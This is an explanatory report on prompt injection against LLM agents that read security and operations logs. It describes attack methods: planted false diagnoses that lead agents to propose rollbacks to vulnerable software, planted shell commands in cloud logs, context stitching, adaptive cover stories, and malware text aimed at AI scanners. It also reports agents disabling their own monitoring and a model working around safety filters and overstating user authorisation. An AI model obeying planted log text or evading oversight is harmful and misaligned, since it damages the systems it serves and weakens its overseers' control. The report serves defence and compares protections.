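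Wolf Solutions also found models that described an attack correctly and still rated it harmless. One with 32 billion parameters identified an attempt to steal a password file but rated it informational with 95 per cent confidence. A person reading the description would notice the mistake, but a program that read only the severity rating would close the alert.

### How many records the model reads at once

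Pandey and Bhujang gave their model one record at a time. In practice, a search program usually picks a batch of records, and the planted text can have an effect only if the batch includes it. The Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested this with five small open models and 2,250 runs. The planted text was in a browser description and was meant to make the summary tell analysts to email the attacker about the incident. It succeeded in 362 runs, or 16.1 per cent.

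Most of the successes came from small batches. With one planted entry among ten log entries, the attack worked in 60.4 per cent of runs. With one among 50, it never worked, even though the search program delivered the planted entry to the model every time. Repeating the planted entry cut the success rate to 13.6 per cent in a batch of ten, perhaps because the models treated the repetition as noise, but raised it from zero to 14 per cent in a batch of 50. In two of the nine conditions, the search program never picked the planted entry, so those conditions did not test the models' resistance.

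The result for large batches offers Larkfield little reassurance, because its LLM reads the records behind a single alert. These are usually a small batch, and the attacker's own requests triggered the alert. Small firms and quiet nights also produce small batches. The 96 per cent that Pandey and Bhujang measured on single records may therefore overstate the risk for a report on a whole day's logs but be a fairer guide to an alert with few records.

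An attacker can also spread one piece of text over several records. Karanjai and colleagues call this context stitching, and it succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their tests. It gets past filters that inspect each record separately because no single fragment looks suspicious, but the model reads the fragments together. Larkfield's limit of 200 characters applies to each field separately, so an attacker can fit five times as much text into five requests as into one.

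The LogInject benchmark contains 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them with planted text. Across three commercial models without added defences, attacks succeeded 83.4 per cent of the time on average. This is about three times Pandey and Bhujang's figure, but the two studies count different things. LogInject also includes attacks meant to create false alarms, extract information or take over the output. Pandey and Bhujang's average covers attempts to hide or play down an attack, including two kinds of text that almost never worked.

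Karanjai and colleagues then combined input filters, stricter instructions and checks on the output. This reduced successful attacks by 90.4 per cent, but 8.4 per cent of attempts still succeeded. An outsider can easily reword the text and send another request. If each attempt had an independent 8.4 per cent chance of success, 12 attempts would give the attacker about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since a model that rejects one false claim will often reject a similar one.

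### Cover stories and newer models

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested an attacker who does try again, against two newer Google models, Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The test used a simulated company based on what Google has published about its own infrastructure. The models received alerts with the events behind them and could close any alert they judged harmless. Their instructions were to treat every field as untrusted data.

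Fixed override text caused Flash-Lite to close only one case wrongly and did not cause Gemini 4 to close any, which agrees with Pandey and Bhujang's results for labels. Canale then had another model write text for the fields that an attacker controls and revise it after each failure, with only the verdict as feedback. Flash-Lite wrongly closed 22 per cent of the cases after one attempt and 56 per cent within eight. Gemini 4 wrongly closed 17 per cent after one attempt, and three more attempts did not increase that figure. These percentages exclude cases that the models had already closed without any planted text.

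The successful texts offered innocent explanations, such as an authorised debugging session, a routine health check or a ticket number, rather than giving the model orders. An instruction to treat the field as data does not help here, because a false explanation can mislead the model even when it is treated as data. A human analyst might believe it too, but could look for the ticket in a system that the attacker can't write to.

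The test covered only 27 cases for Flash-Lite and 24 for Gemini 4. It favours the attacker by revealing the verdict, which an outsider would usually have to guess from whether Larkfield blocked the next request. It also favours the defender, because the model that wrote the cover stories was small and had a limited budget. The 17 per cent for Gemini 4 is better read as evidence that a recent model can still be misled than as an estimate of how often Larkfield's model would be.

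Canale also measured how many attacks the models dismissed when no attacker had planted text in the logs. In one simulated run, earlier stages of the system had detected 39 attacks. Gemini 4's decisions left 12 of them with no open alert, and Flash-Lite's left 17. The models also closed about 90 per cent of the false alarms. These cases were harder than Pandey and Bhujang's because the simulation included legitimate activity that resembles an attack. So a missed attack is not in itself a sign of planted text, and a test that counts only misses will overstate how many of them planted text caused.

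Citations do not reveal these mistakes. Canale asked the models to list the events they had relied on, and every event they cited was in the evidence. A summary at Larkfield could likewise cite only real records and still reach the wrong conclusion.

### Malware that carries text for AI analysts

Researchers carried out all the log attacks described so far. Criminals and state-linked groups have begun to plant similar text in malware, because many security tools now extract the text from a suspicious file and ask an LLM about it. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, describes four malware families that contain such text, with 84 samples that the security group Cisco Talos collected between January 2025 and July 2026.

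The earliest example, FRUITSHELL, is a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It opens with a comment, which has no effect when the script runs, written to convince AI readers that the file only generates prime numbers and needs no analysis. Over the next 15 months, the same comment appeared word for word in nine unrelated scripts from at least four authors. Its popularity is weak evidence that it works, since copying a comment takes no effort. In Fetterman's tests, the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35 per cent of runs. Fetterman adds that defenders can always detect such text, because the model can only take it in if it is readable.

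Some attackers put a request for help with a nuclear or biological weapon in their malware, hoping that the model's safety training will make it refuse to analyse the whole file. In June 2026, *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that a campaign called Hades was using this method to stop scanners before they reached the harmful code. Russian hackers put a fake nuclear-weapon request in a malicious script, according to *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026). The security company ESET uses the name GuardBreaker for a code comment with the same purpose, and its *GuardBreaker* points out that a refusal could help the attacker. *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that North Korea-linked malware for Apple computers also contains text aimed at AI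 triage tools.

An outsider could fit the same kind of request into a browser description. If Larkfield's LLM refused to process the batch, the engineer would get no summary, which is at least easier to notice than a false one.

These cases show that real attackers expect an LLM to examine their work. They are weaker evidence about logs, where an attacker controls only a few fields instead of a whole file. But the lack of known log attacks is also weak evidence that they don't happen. Researchers can search thousands of malware samples for planted text because security companies share them, but firms rarely share their logs. An engineer who has read a reassuring summary also has little reason to search the logs.

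## What happens when the log-reading model can run commands

A misleading summary does damage only when it leads a person to act wrongly or fail to act. Larkfield's agent can also run repair commands, so text written by an outsider can lead it to change the firm's systems before anyone has read its conclusions.

Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) rank such agents by autonomy in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*. From least to most autonomous, these are: read-only assistants, agents that suggest repairs, agents that draft and check a change, and controllers that make changes continuously and verify the results themselves. After reviewing 185 sources, they conclude that the evidence is fairly strong for agents that retrieve information and diagnose faults, and much less complete for agents that change configurations.

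### Planting a fault and its repair

Pasquini and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) built AIOpsDoom, a tool that attacks operations agents. The attacker has no account, can use only the target's public website, and does not know which model the agent uses or which parts of a request the target logs.

The tool first explores the site and collects the pages and forms that accept input. It then provokes errors by sending malformed requests and asking for pages that do not exist, putting the planted text in every field it can safely alter. Errors are useful to the attacker because developers deliberately record them in detail, often with the input that caused them. Because the tool tries so many fields, the attacker does not need to know which ones reach the log.

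The planted text gives a false explanation for the errors and a repair that would supposedly stop them. The explanation sounds plausible because the attacker caused the errors and can choose ones that fit it. A scan from outside may also reveal which web server the target runs, so the attacker can name the right product. The repair is the change the attacker wants, such as replacing a database program with an old version that has a known security flaw.

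The errors then set off an alert. In the experiments, this happened when more than 100 requests failed within 60 seconds. The alert helps the attacker because it starts the agent that will read the planted text. Some agents respond to support tickets instead, and an attacker who can file a ticket can write the alert as well as the evidence. Others inspect the system on a schedule, so the attacker only has to leave errors in the logs and wait.

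Finally, the agent investigates and either proposes a repair or carries it out. In one run that Pasquini and colleagues describe, the agent queried performance measurements four times before it opened the web server's logs and read the planted text. It blamed the errors on outdated server software and recommended an upgrade from a source that the attacker had named. Installing that upgrade would let anyone who controlled the source run code on the server.

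### How often the agents proposed the harmful repair

The experiments used three demonstration applications (a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking system), two agent designs and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker had one of three goals: to add a malicious software source, to return a service to a vulnerable version, or to weaken a security setting. Pasquini and colleagues ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for a total of 180 trials. None of the applications had a real fault, so the correct conclusion was that somebody was sending bad requests.

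A trial counted as a success for the attacker if the agent's proposed repair matched the one the attacker wanted. Another LLM made the comparison, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 trials they checked by hand.

| Trials | Attacker's success rate (per cent) |
|---|---|
| All 180 | 90 |
| GPT-4o | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 |
| Social network | 97 |
| Online shop | 92 |
| Hotel booking system | 82 |
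| Vulnerable older version | 93 |
| Malicious software source | 88 |
| Weaker security setting | 88 |

The hotel system was the hardest to attack because outsiders could write only to its request traces, which recorded only web addresses. Encoding garbled the planted text, and the agents sometimes ignored what was left, but most of the attacks still worked. In the online shop, the attack succeeded 92 per cent of the time, even though it left only about one tainted record for every 18 requests and the agents had many more clean records to read.

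Larkfield's short list of repair commands would have stopped some of these attacks, since its agent can't add a software source. But the agent can return a program to an earlier version, and attacks with that goal succeeded most often. Pasquini and colleagues think this is because rolling back a program most resembles a normal repair.

The attack also worked without an alert. In 15 further trials, an agent inspected the applications on a schedule, without being told of any problem, and the attack succeeded 11 times. These trials used the combination of agent and model that had resisted best.

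### Why a false diagnosis works where an order fails

The researchers also tried ordinary injection text. They attached the harmful repair to ten well-known openings, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions and requests to play a character without rules. They used the conditions that had been easiest for the attacker and switched off the external safeguards available for GPT-4o. None of the attempts worked. In just over half, the agent identified the text as malicious and suggested countermeasures. In most of the others, it ignored the text and reported on the errors.

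Following such an order would mean abandoning the task, which developers have trained their models to resist. A false diagnosis instead helps the agent complete its task. Larkfield wants its agent to find the cause of an alert and a way to fix it, and the planted text supplies both. Pasquini and colleagues call the method adversarial reward-hacking, after the tendency of AI systems to reach a measured goal by a shortcut their designers did not intend, though here the attacker provides the shortcut.

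Telling the model to treat log fields as data gives little protection against a false diagnosis, because a false diagnosis contains no instructions. The innocent explanations that misled Gemini 4 in Canale's test contained none either.

The obvious weakness of the planted text is that a record of a failed request has no good reason to contain repair advice. GPT-4.1 disregarded such records more often than GPT-4o did. But even in the more elaborate agent design, which supervises the agent's steps and draws on past failures, GPT-4.1 proposed the attacker's repair in 82 per cent of trials.

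Human approval can fail for similar reasons. The attacker chooses a repair that an engineer would consider routine, and the agent may then make it more convincing. In the run described above, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server and included it in its report. The attacker had not supplied that detail, and an approver who checked it would have found it correct.

No human approvers took part in the study, so the 90 per cent figure measures how often a person would receive a harmful proposal. Nobody knows how many of those proposals people would accept. At Larkfield, useful checks outside the logs would include finding out whether clients are having trouble with the portal and whether the older version has published flaws.

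### Commands hidden in cloud logs

Pasquini and colleagues scored what the agents proposed, whereas *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) recorded the commands that agents tried to run. Its benchmark consists of 42 logs, error reports and similar records stored in Amazon's cloud. Ten are harmless, and the other 32 contain planted commands that would, for example, grant extra access rights, copy data out, or download and run a program. Some of the planted text is an obvious attempt to override the agent's instructions. Other examples imitate official repair steps, with invented procedure numbers, or split the command across several lines.

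Eight models each worked on the 32 attack records five times, giving 160 trials per model. Shah's test program intercepted every command, so none ran. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the agents issued a planted command word for word, and the percentage in which they issued any command that Shah classed as dangerous.

| Model | Planted command | Any dangerous command | Planted command, when told not to act | Dangerous command on harmless logs |
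|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2 | 99.4 | 30.0 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8 | 88.1 | 1.9 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5 | 62.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1 | 41.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6 | 57.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9 | 42.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 0.6 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 19.4 | 0 | 0 |

Six of the eight models issued planted commands that would have let the attacker run their own code, but the two Claude models never did. The choice of model matters a great deal, although 160 trials can't rule out a true rate of about two per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

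GPT-4o did much better in Shah's trials than in the AIOpsDoom trials, where 96 per cent of attacks on it succeeded. Scoring probably explains part of the difference, since Shah counted an attack as successful only if the model reproduced the planted command exactly, while Pasquini and colleagues also accepted an equivalent repair. The AIOpsDoom attacker also caused real errors that supported the false diagnosis. In both studies, GPT-4o resisted crude text but accepted text that looked like routine work. It refused one of Shah's obvious overrides in all five trials, but ran a command with an invented procedure number in all five. Devstral 2 justified running one planted command by saying that the logs documented the resolution.

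Recognising an attack did not always stop a model from issuing a harmful command. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted text in 72 per cent of trials and never copied a planted command, but in 19.4 per cent it issued a dangerous command of its own. It issued none on the harmless logs, which suggests that the planted text influenced it indirectly. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro found a command suspicious, removed the web address that would have received stolen data, and issued the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system if it had run.

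The trials in the fourth column used the same prompt with an added instruction to report findings and not make repairs. This brought seven of the models below two per cent, and Llama 3.3 to 30 per cent. The instruction is easy to add, but Shah counted only the commands that models issued, so a report that recommended the planted command to an engineer would have counted as a success for the defence. The instruction would also stop Larkfield's agent from doing the repairs it was installed for.

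Shah also tried the opposite instruction, telling the models to carry out any repair they identified. In the 30 trials per model that involved running an attacker's code, GPT-4o's count rose from 22 to 28, while Llama's fell from 29 to 19.

### Filters that miss the planted text

Shah passed the 32 attack records through several companies' filters, which scan an LLM's input for injected instructions. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught one, an obvious override, and Google's Model Armor caught none. An open-source filter from ProtectAI caught one and wrongly flagged a harmless record. Amazon's filter does not inspect the results of an agent's tools, so it did not check the logs.

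The filters did detect the same planted text when Shah submitted it without the surrounding log format. According to Shah, this is because developers train these filters on direct orders, and timestamps, error levels and service names make an order look like ordinary operational text. When Shah reported the problem, Google replied that "safety guardrail bypasses in our AI products are not in scope" for its reward programme.

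Pasquini and colleagues had similar results with false diagnoses. Microsoft's filter and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed all of them, and DataSentinel, a research system, caught 15 per cent. These filters examined each line separately, so the length of the log does not explain the misses. A filter that looks for instructions has little to detect in a claim that a server is out of date. The researchers' own defence, AIOpsShield, avoids the problem by replacing text from outsiders without judging it.

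### Dangerous commands without an attacker

An agent can also do damage when nobody has attacked it. Llama 3.3 issued dangerous commands in 22 of its 50 trials on harmless logs. Some of those logs listed the steps engineers had taken to resolve past incidents, which Shah included to see whether a model would repeat old repairs. If Larkfield's agent reran a firewall change from last month's incident report, it could cut off clients.

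Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands on 18 per cent of harmless logs and 15.6 per cent of attack logs, so planted text was probably not the only cause. Both figures are rough, because there were only ten harmless records and Shah identified dangerous commands by matching patterns in their wording. Some of those commands may have been reasonable repairs. None of the models issued a dangerous command on a harmless log when told not to act.

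An agent can also misdiagnose faults when no one is attacking it. Pasquini and colleagues gave an agent using GPT-4.1 tasks with real faults, such as a wrongly configured network port, and no attacker. The agent detected a fault in eight of nine runs and repaired the system in four, but it never correctly diagnosed the cause. An agent that seldom finds the true cause may be more likely to accept a false one from the log, though the study did not test this.

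Agents may also misread their instructions. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI found two cases in October in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping the agent does not undo what it has already done.

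If Larkfield removed all text written by outsiders from its logs, it would prevent the attacks in this section but none of these errors. Narrower permissions would limit the damage from both.

### What has improved in newer models

Newer models have replaced most of those in the two studies, and Anthropic's results suggest that resistance to injected instructions has improved. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists them better than Sonnet 4.6, the model that never copied a planted command in Shah's test. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Three weeks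 later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, concludes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. The analysis also found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. These findings need not contradict the Gray Swan result, because a model can improve on one benchmark and get worse on others.

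The success of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 depended heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported that an attack in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent. Safeguards reduced the latter figure to 57.1 per cent. Repeated attempts helped the attacker a great deal, but less than they would have if each attempt had been independent, in which case eight would have been enough to pass 78 per cent.

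Some remaining weaknesses matter for log reading. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. The false-authority text that misled GPT-4o mini in Pandey and Bhujang's study contained that kind of claim. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models in Anthropic's comparison, and Anthropic warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

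Newer models still occasionally exceed their instructions. In fewer than 0.01 per cent of the responses that Anthropic monitored internally, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or started other agents with those checks disabled. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task and sometimes overstated what the user had authorised.

Anthropic's injection tests for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cover coding, operating a computer and browsing the web. Larkfield's agent does a different job, and the attack that most often succeeded against agents like it contains no instruction for a model to refuse. A good score is a reason to prefer one model over another, but the tests do not measure how often a model would accept a false diagnosis. The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced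 the next versions ten weeks after the company published the 5.1 results.

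## Protecting a log-reading model

Outsiders can mislead any model Larkfield can obtain, so the firm's security team has to limit what a misled model can do. The team can remove permissions, keep untrusted text away from the model, restrict its output to a fixed format, check its commands against a policy, require approval for changes, and keep some alerts out of its control. Each measure has a drawback, and some prevent the agent from doing part of what the firm wanted it to do.

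### Why a better prompt or filter is not enough

David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection mainly to warn against waiting for a similar fix. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by separating commands from values, and LLMs lack this separation. SQL injection peaked around 2010, and safer defaults became common only after a decade of breaches. David C fears that organisations will repeat this history if they add LLMs to most of their applications without planning for prompt injection.

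The practical advice is to assume that anyone who can write to the model's input can use every tool the model has, and to limit what those tools can do with ordinary software. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, the task may not suit an LLM. David C also recommends caution about products that claim to stop prompt injection, and about filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can always reword the text.

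Studies of attackers who adapt to a defence support this advice. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In a typical automated attack, a program writes a batch of texts, tries them on the defended system and rewrites the ones that come closest to working. The developers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

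One defence marks parts of the input with special delimiters, much like the tags that Pandey and Bhujang tested. Another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks on these two defences succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Adaptive attacks also beat three filters, including Google's Model Armor, more than 90 per cent of the time, and a fourth, PIGuard, 71 per cent of the time. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against careless attackers.

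These attackers had plenty of computing power and could see the filters' confidence scores, which a stranger sending requests to Larkfield could not see. But attackers can also adapt with few resources. *AutoDojo* (2026) used a small number of queries to improve its attacks on ten defences. PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o mini, but 28 per cent of the improved attacks succeeded.

Newer models resist prompt injection better, but attackers can use newer models too. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI agents share notes while searching for text that would make a model call an unrelated tool. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model they tested, withstood the first 150 attempts in 87 of 100 scenarios and all 320 attempts in 66 scenarios. When a weaker Gemini model ran the attack, Argon withstood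 150 attempts in almost every scenario.

Three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, each resisted the attack in only one scenario. This matters if Larkfield wants to run a model on its own servers to keep its logs private. The tests exaggerate the danger in some ways, since the researchers switched off the external safeguards around the Gemini models and chose harmless tool calls, which a model is less likely to refuse. An outsider would also see less of the model's response than the researchers did, but they could practise on a private copy of the same model before sending anything to Larkfield.

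*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), however, describes a training method that kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10 per cent. It teaches the model to judge whether an instruction in the data is relevant to the user's task. This training may help less against a false diagnosis, which looks relevant to an operations agent's task.

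A filter designed for security logs also did well in its developers' own test. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to distinguish logs that describe an attack from logs that contain an attacker's instructions. This raised detection from 25 to 94.5 per cent, with one false alarm in 1,000 harmless lines. The median delay rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds because an accepted message needed three model calls. When a small model screened messages first, the median delay fell to 0.18 seconds, but detection fell to 58 per cent.

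The researchers took the 200 test messages from collections of harmful requests, placed them inside log lines and sometimes disguised them. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the filter would stop text meant to cause a false diagnosis. The researchers also didn't adapt the messages to get past this particular filter. In Shah's LogJack test, where the planted text looked like routine operations work, commercial filters caught almost none of it.

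### Removing permissions

The simplest protection is to take away commands the agent can do without. Shah points out that planted text can't make an agent change a system if the agent can only read logs and look up settings. Larkfield could remove only the riskiest automatic repairs. Rollbacks are a good candidate, since attackers in the AIOpsDoom trials succeeded most often when they asked for an older, vulnerable version. The agent could still restart the portal and add temporary firewall blocks, but it could no longer delete firewall rules. On some nights, the engineer on call would have to do a rollback by hand.

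The team must make these changes in the agent's account permissions, because a model that has been told never to delete a firewall rule can still delete one. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of agents' instruction files in which 84 to 96 per cent of the security rules had no matching control in the surrounding software.

Permissions that look harmless can be dangerous in combination. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that can only find and move files. Planted text could lead it to find confidential files and move them to a public drive. The standard "find" command can also run programs on the files it finds, so the paper recommends a search tool without that feature. Even an agent with no repair commands can give the engineer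 a false summary.

### Replacing outsiders' text before the model reads it

Larkfield could also keep planted text from reaching the model. AIOpsShield, which Pasquini and colleagues built after their attack tool, replaces only the parts of a log line that an outsider can choose. This is possible because programs write most log lines from a limited set of templates, so a defender can find out beforehand where outsiders' text will appear.

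Before the agent goes live, AIOpsShield uses the same crawler and request generator as AIOpsDoom, but sends a unique marker string through every field instead of planted text. Staff can add any pages or forms that the crawler missed. AIOpsShield then searches all the logs, metrics and traces for the marker, including copies in a different case or encoding. Each record that contains the marker shows a place where an outsider can write.

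AIOpsShield turns each of these records into a template. If the record has a strict structure, such as JSON, ordinary code can do this. For looser text, an LLM writes a search pattern and gives each variable part a descriptive name. Real attackers may use characters that the marker lacks, so the software makes five versions of the record, each with a random string in place of the marker, and asks the LLM for one pattern that fits them all. If the pattern fails, the LLM tries again. Pasquini and colleagues still recommend that a person check the result. Outsiders can't interfere with the LLM at this stage because the records contain only the defender's own test data.

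Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield compares the telemetry with the templates before the agent reads it. Here is how it would treat one line from Larkfield's portal, with a description in place of the attacker's text:

| Stage | Log line |
|---|---|
| Set-up | 09:14:07 login failed, unknown user ZQX7714, address 203.0.113.9 |
| Template | (time) login failed, unknown user (username, untrusted), address (address) |
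| Attack | 02:51:33 login failed, unknown user (a sentence that blames an old program and names a repair), address 198.51.100.24 |
| What the agent reads | 02:51:33 login failed, unknown user username#12, address 198.51.100.24 |

The same text always receives the same label. If somebody tries one user name 300 times, the agent reads 300 entries for username#12 and can still detect repeated attempts on one account. The label doesn't show whether the name was "admin" or a client's. The original record stays in the log store, where an engineer can read it.

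### How far the replacement can be trusted

Pasquini and colleagues' set-up produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel booking system and 132 for the online shop. When they repeated the attacks that had succeeded 90 per cent of the time, none succeeded. This is the strongest result for any defence against false diagnoses in logs, and the defence does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

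But the test favoured the defence, because the attack and the defence shared their tools and the defender had already searched the places where the attacker would look. An attacker with a different tool might find a field that the defender had missed. Pasquini and colleagues reply that defenders have the advantage, since they can read the source code and add entry points themselves. That should be true of Larkfield's own portal, but less so of purchased software whose code the firm can't see.

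A line that matches no template reaches the agent unchanged, and an attacker might deliberately cause a mismatch. One of Pasquini and colleagues' example patterns assumes that a user name contains no line break, so it might not match if a program recorded a name with one. Larkfield could withhold every unmatched line, but then it would need templates for all its log messages, including those that contain nothing from outsiders. It would also hide any new error message, which might be the one the agent needs.

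The templates also go out of date. A new version of the portal may log an extra field, so the team should repeat the marker test after each release and whenever it connects a new log source. AIOpsShield does not protect against text that arrives by a route the set-up did not cover, such as a malicious tool.

An agent must also be able to diagnose faults without outsiders' text. Pasquini and colleagues tested this on their 12 tasks with real faults and no attacker, running each task three times. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. The difference of one run could easily be due to chance.

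This support is weaker than it looks, because the agent failed every run of five of the tasks with or without AIOpsShield, so those tasks could not have revealed any harm. The faults were also of only two types, a wrongly configured network port and a missing database user, and neither depends on an outsider's wording. If Larkfield's portal crashed whenever a client's name contained an apostrophe, the agent would see only username#12 and could not notice the pattern. Larkfield could add harmless facts to the label, such as the length of the text and whether it contains punctuation, but nobody has tested how much this would help.

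The premise is still plausible for most operations faults. For example, an engineer investigating why a service has run out of memory rarely needs to read the browser description sent by an outside user.

### When outsiders' text is the evidence

In a security investigation, however, AIOpsShield can remove the main evidence. If an attacker tries SQL injection through a web address, AIOpsShield replaces the address. The agent can then see that one visitor sent 40 failed requests, but not whether the visitor was attacking the database or following a broken link. Pasquini and colleagues believe that their attack would also work on AI-run security operations centres, but they tested their defence only on operations faults.

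Larkfield could give the agent the labels and show the original text to the engineer. The screen might show the log fields that triggered the alert next to the summary, as plain text without working links. The engineer could then notice a database command in a request summarised as routine. However, the engineer would have to read the fields, and at three in the morning might read only the summary.

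The firm could instead have a second model, with no tools, read the text and answer set questions about it from a short list of allowed answers. For a web address, it might report whether the text contains a database command, the path of a system file, a script, or none of these. The agent would receive only the answer. Planted text could still cause a wrong answer, but it could not pass a repair or a cover story to the agent.

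Limiting the model to a fixed set of answers doesn't stop it from choosing a wrong one. In Pandey and Bhujang's study, attacks that claimed false authority still made the model choose the wrong label a third of the time. Larkfield should therefore ask the model what the text contains, not whether the activity is harmless or authorised. Ordinary software can check authorisation against a calendar of planned security tests that outsiders can't edit.

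*Agentic Cloud Decoys* recommends a less strict approach. Software shortens the text, neutralises its special characters and marks where it begins and ends. The model then receives the text with an instruction identifying it as data. This preserves more evidence, but the model still reads the attacker's claim, so the approach suits an agent that can only write a report.

### Design patterns for agents

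Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that anyone can currently make a general-purpose agent reliably safe. They propose six designs for agents with narrower jobs, based on the principle that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger a consequential action. None of their ten case studies covers a log reader, but Larkfield could adapt the designs as follows.

| Pattern | Possible use at Larkfield | What planted text could still do |
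|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns an engineer's request into a prepared command and never sees the result | Nothing, because the model reads no logs |
| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its searches and repairs before it reads a log | Change a detail, such as the address to block |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call labels each record, and ordinary code counts the labels | Falsify the label on its own record |
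| Dual LLM | A model without tools extracts facts for a model that has tools | Falsify a fact |
| Code, then execute | The agent writes a program for the investigation before software runs it on the logs | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software turns a client's support ticket into a search, then deletes the ticket's wording from the model's input | Influence the choice of search |

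The action selector is the safest option, but it prevents the model from reading logs, which is the job Larkfield installed it to do. Planning in advance suits routine checks better than diagnosis, where the result of one search determines the next. Pasquini and colleagues similarly object to defences that rely on knowing an agent's expected behaviour, because incident response is so open-ended.

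Map-reduce fits the first sorting of alerts well. Each model call reads only one record, so an attacker can't spread a message over several requests and have the model put it together. Larkfield would pay for a call per record, and the model would miss any attack visible only by comparing records. The dual LLM suits a full investigation better, and the model that extracts fixed facts is an example of it.

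### Fixing the commands and checking them

The form of the agent's output matters most when the output leads to a command. Koutidis and colleagues never let their model write commands. The model selects an action from a fixed list, such as blocking an address, stopping a process or disabling a user, and supplies only a detail such as the address. Ordinary software then builds the command from a template. An attacker may still influence the action and the detail, but can't add a download or a second command.

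Before it sends anything, the software checks that the action is on the list, that the detail has the right format, and that the finished command uses a permitted program and contains no suspicious characters. The system can also take only a limited number of actions at once, and must wait before repeating one on the same target.

In a live test, Koutidis and colleagues produced 54 alerts, and the model proposed 41 actions. Thirty-six correctly blocked the address behind a password-guessing attack. One was meant to stop a process but named the wrong kind of target, so the format check would have rejected it. The other four blocked an address when a valid account was being misused and should have been disabled. Those four would have passed every check. The closed list limited the damage from this mistake, but the intruder could still use the account.

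Checking an address's format isn't enough, since a client's address has the same format as an attacker's. In LevelBlue's demonstration, planted text put a false source address into the summary, and an agent might block an address like that. Larkfield's policy could require that the address match the one its own server recorded for the requests behind the alert. It could also forbid blocking the exchange, the data supplier or the firm's offices, and remove each block after an hour. Enforcing these rules doesn't require AI, so an attacker can't override them with planted instructions.

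Shah proposes a general policy for commands, in which software approves those that only read, sends those that make changes to a person for approval, and blocks any that alter access rights or open a command shell. The policy applies even if nobody has recognised the planted text. Larkfield would have to maintain the rules, and an incomplete rule might block an urgent repair or allow a harmful command.

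Tests of Progent, which checks an agent's actions from outside the model, suggest that such policies withstand attacks adapted to them better than prompts and filters do. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent. An attack designed to get around it succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time, but this was a single handmade attack, a much weaker test than the searches that Nasr and colleagues ran.

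The protection also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed, from 47.5 to 20.8 per cent in a workplace chat application and from 56.3 to 28.5 per cent in an office application. The agent needed about 15 times as many model calls. Progent uses an LLM to update its policies, which probably accounts for some of the extra calls. Larkfield has only a few repair commands, so it could write a fixed policy by hand.

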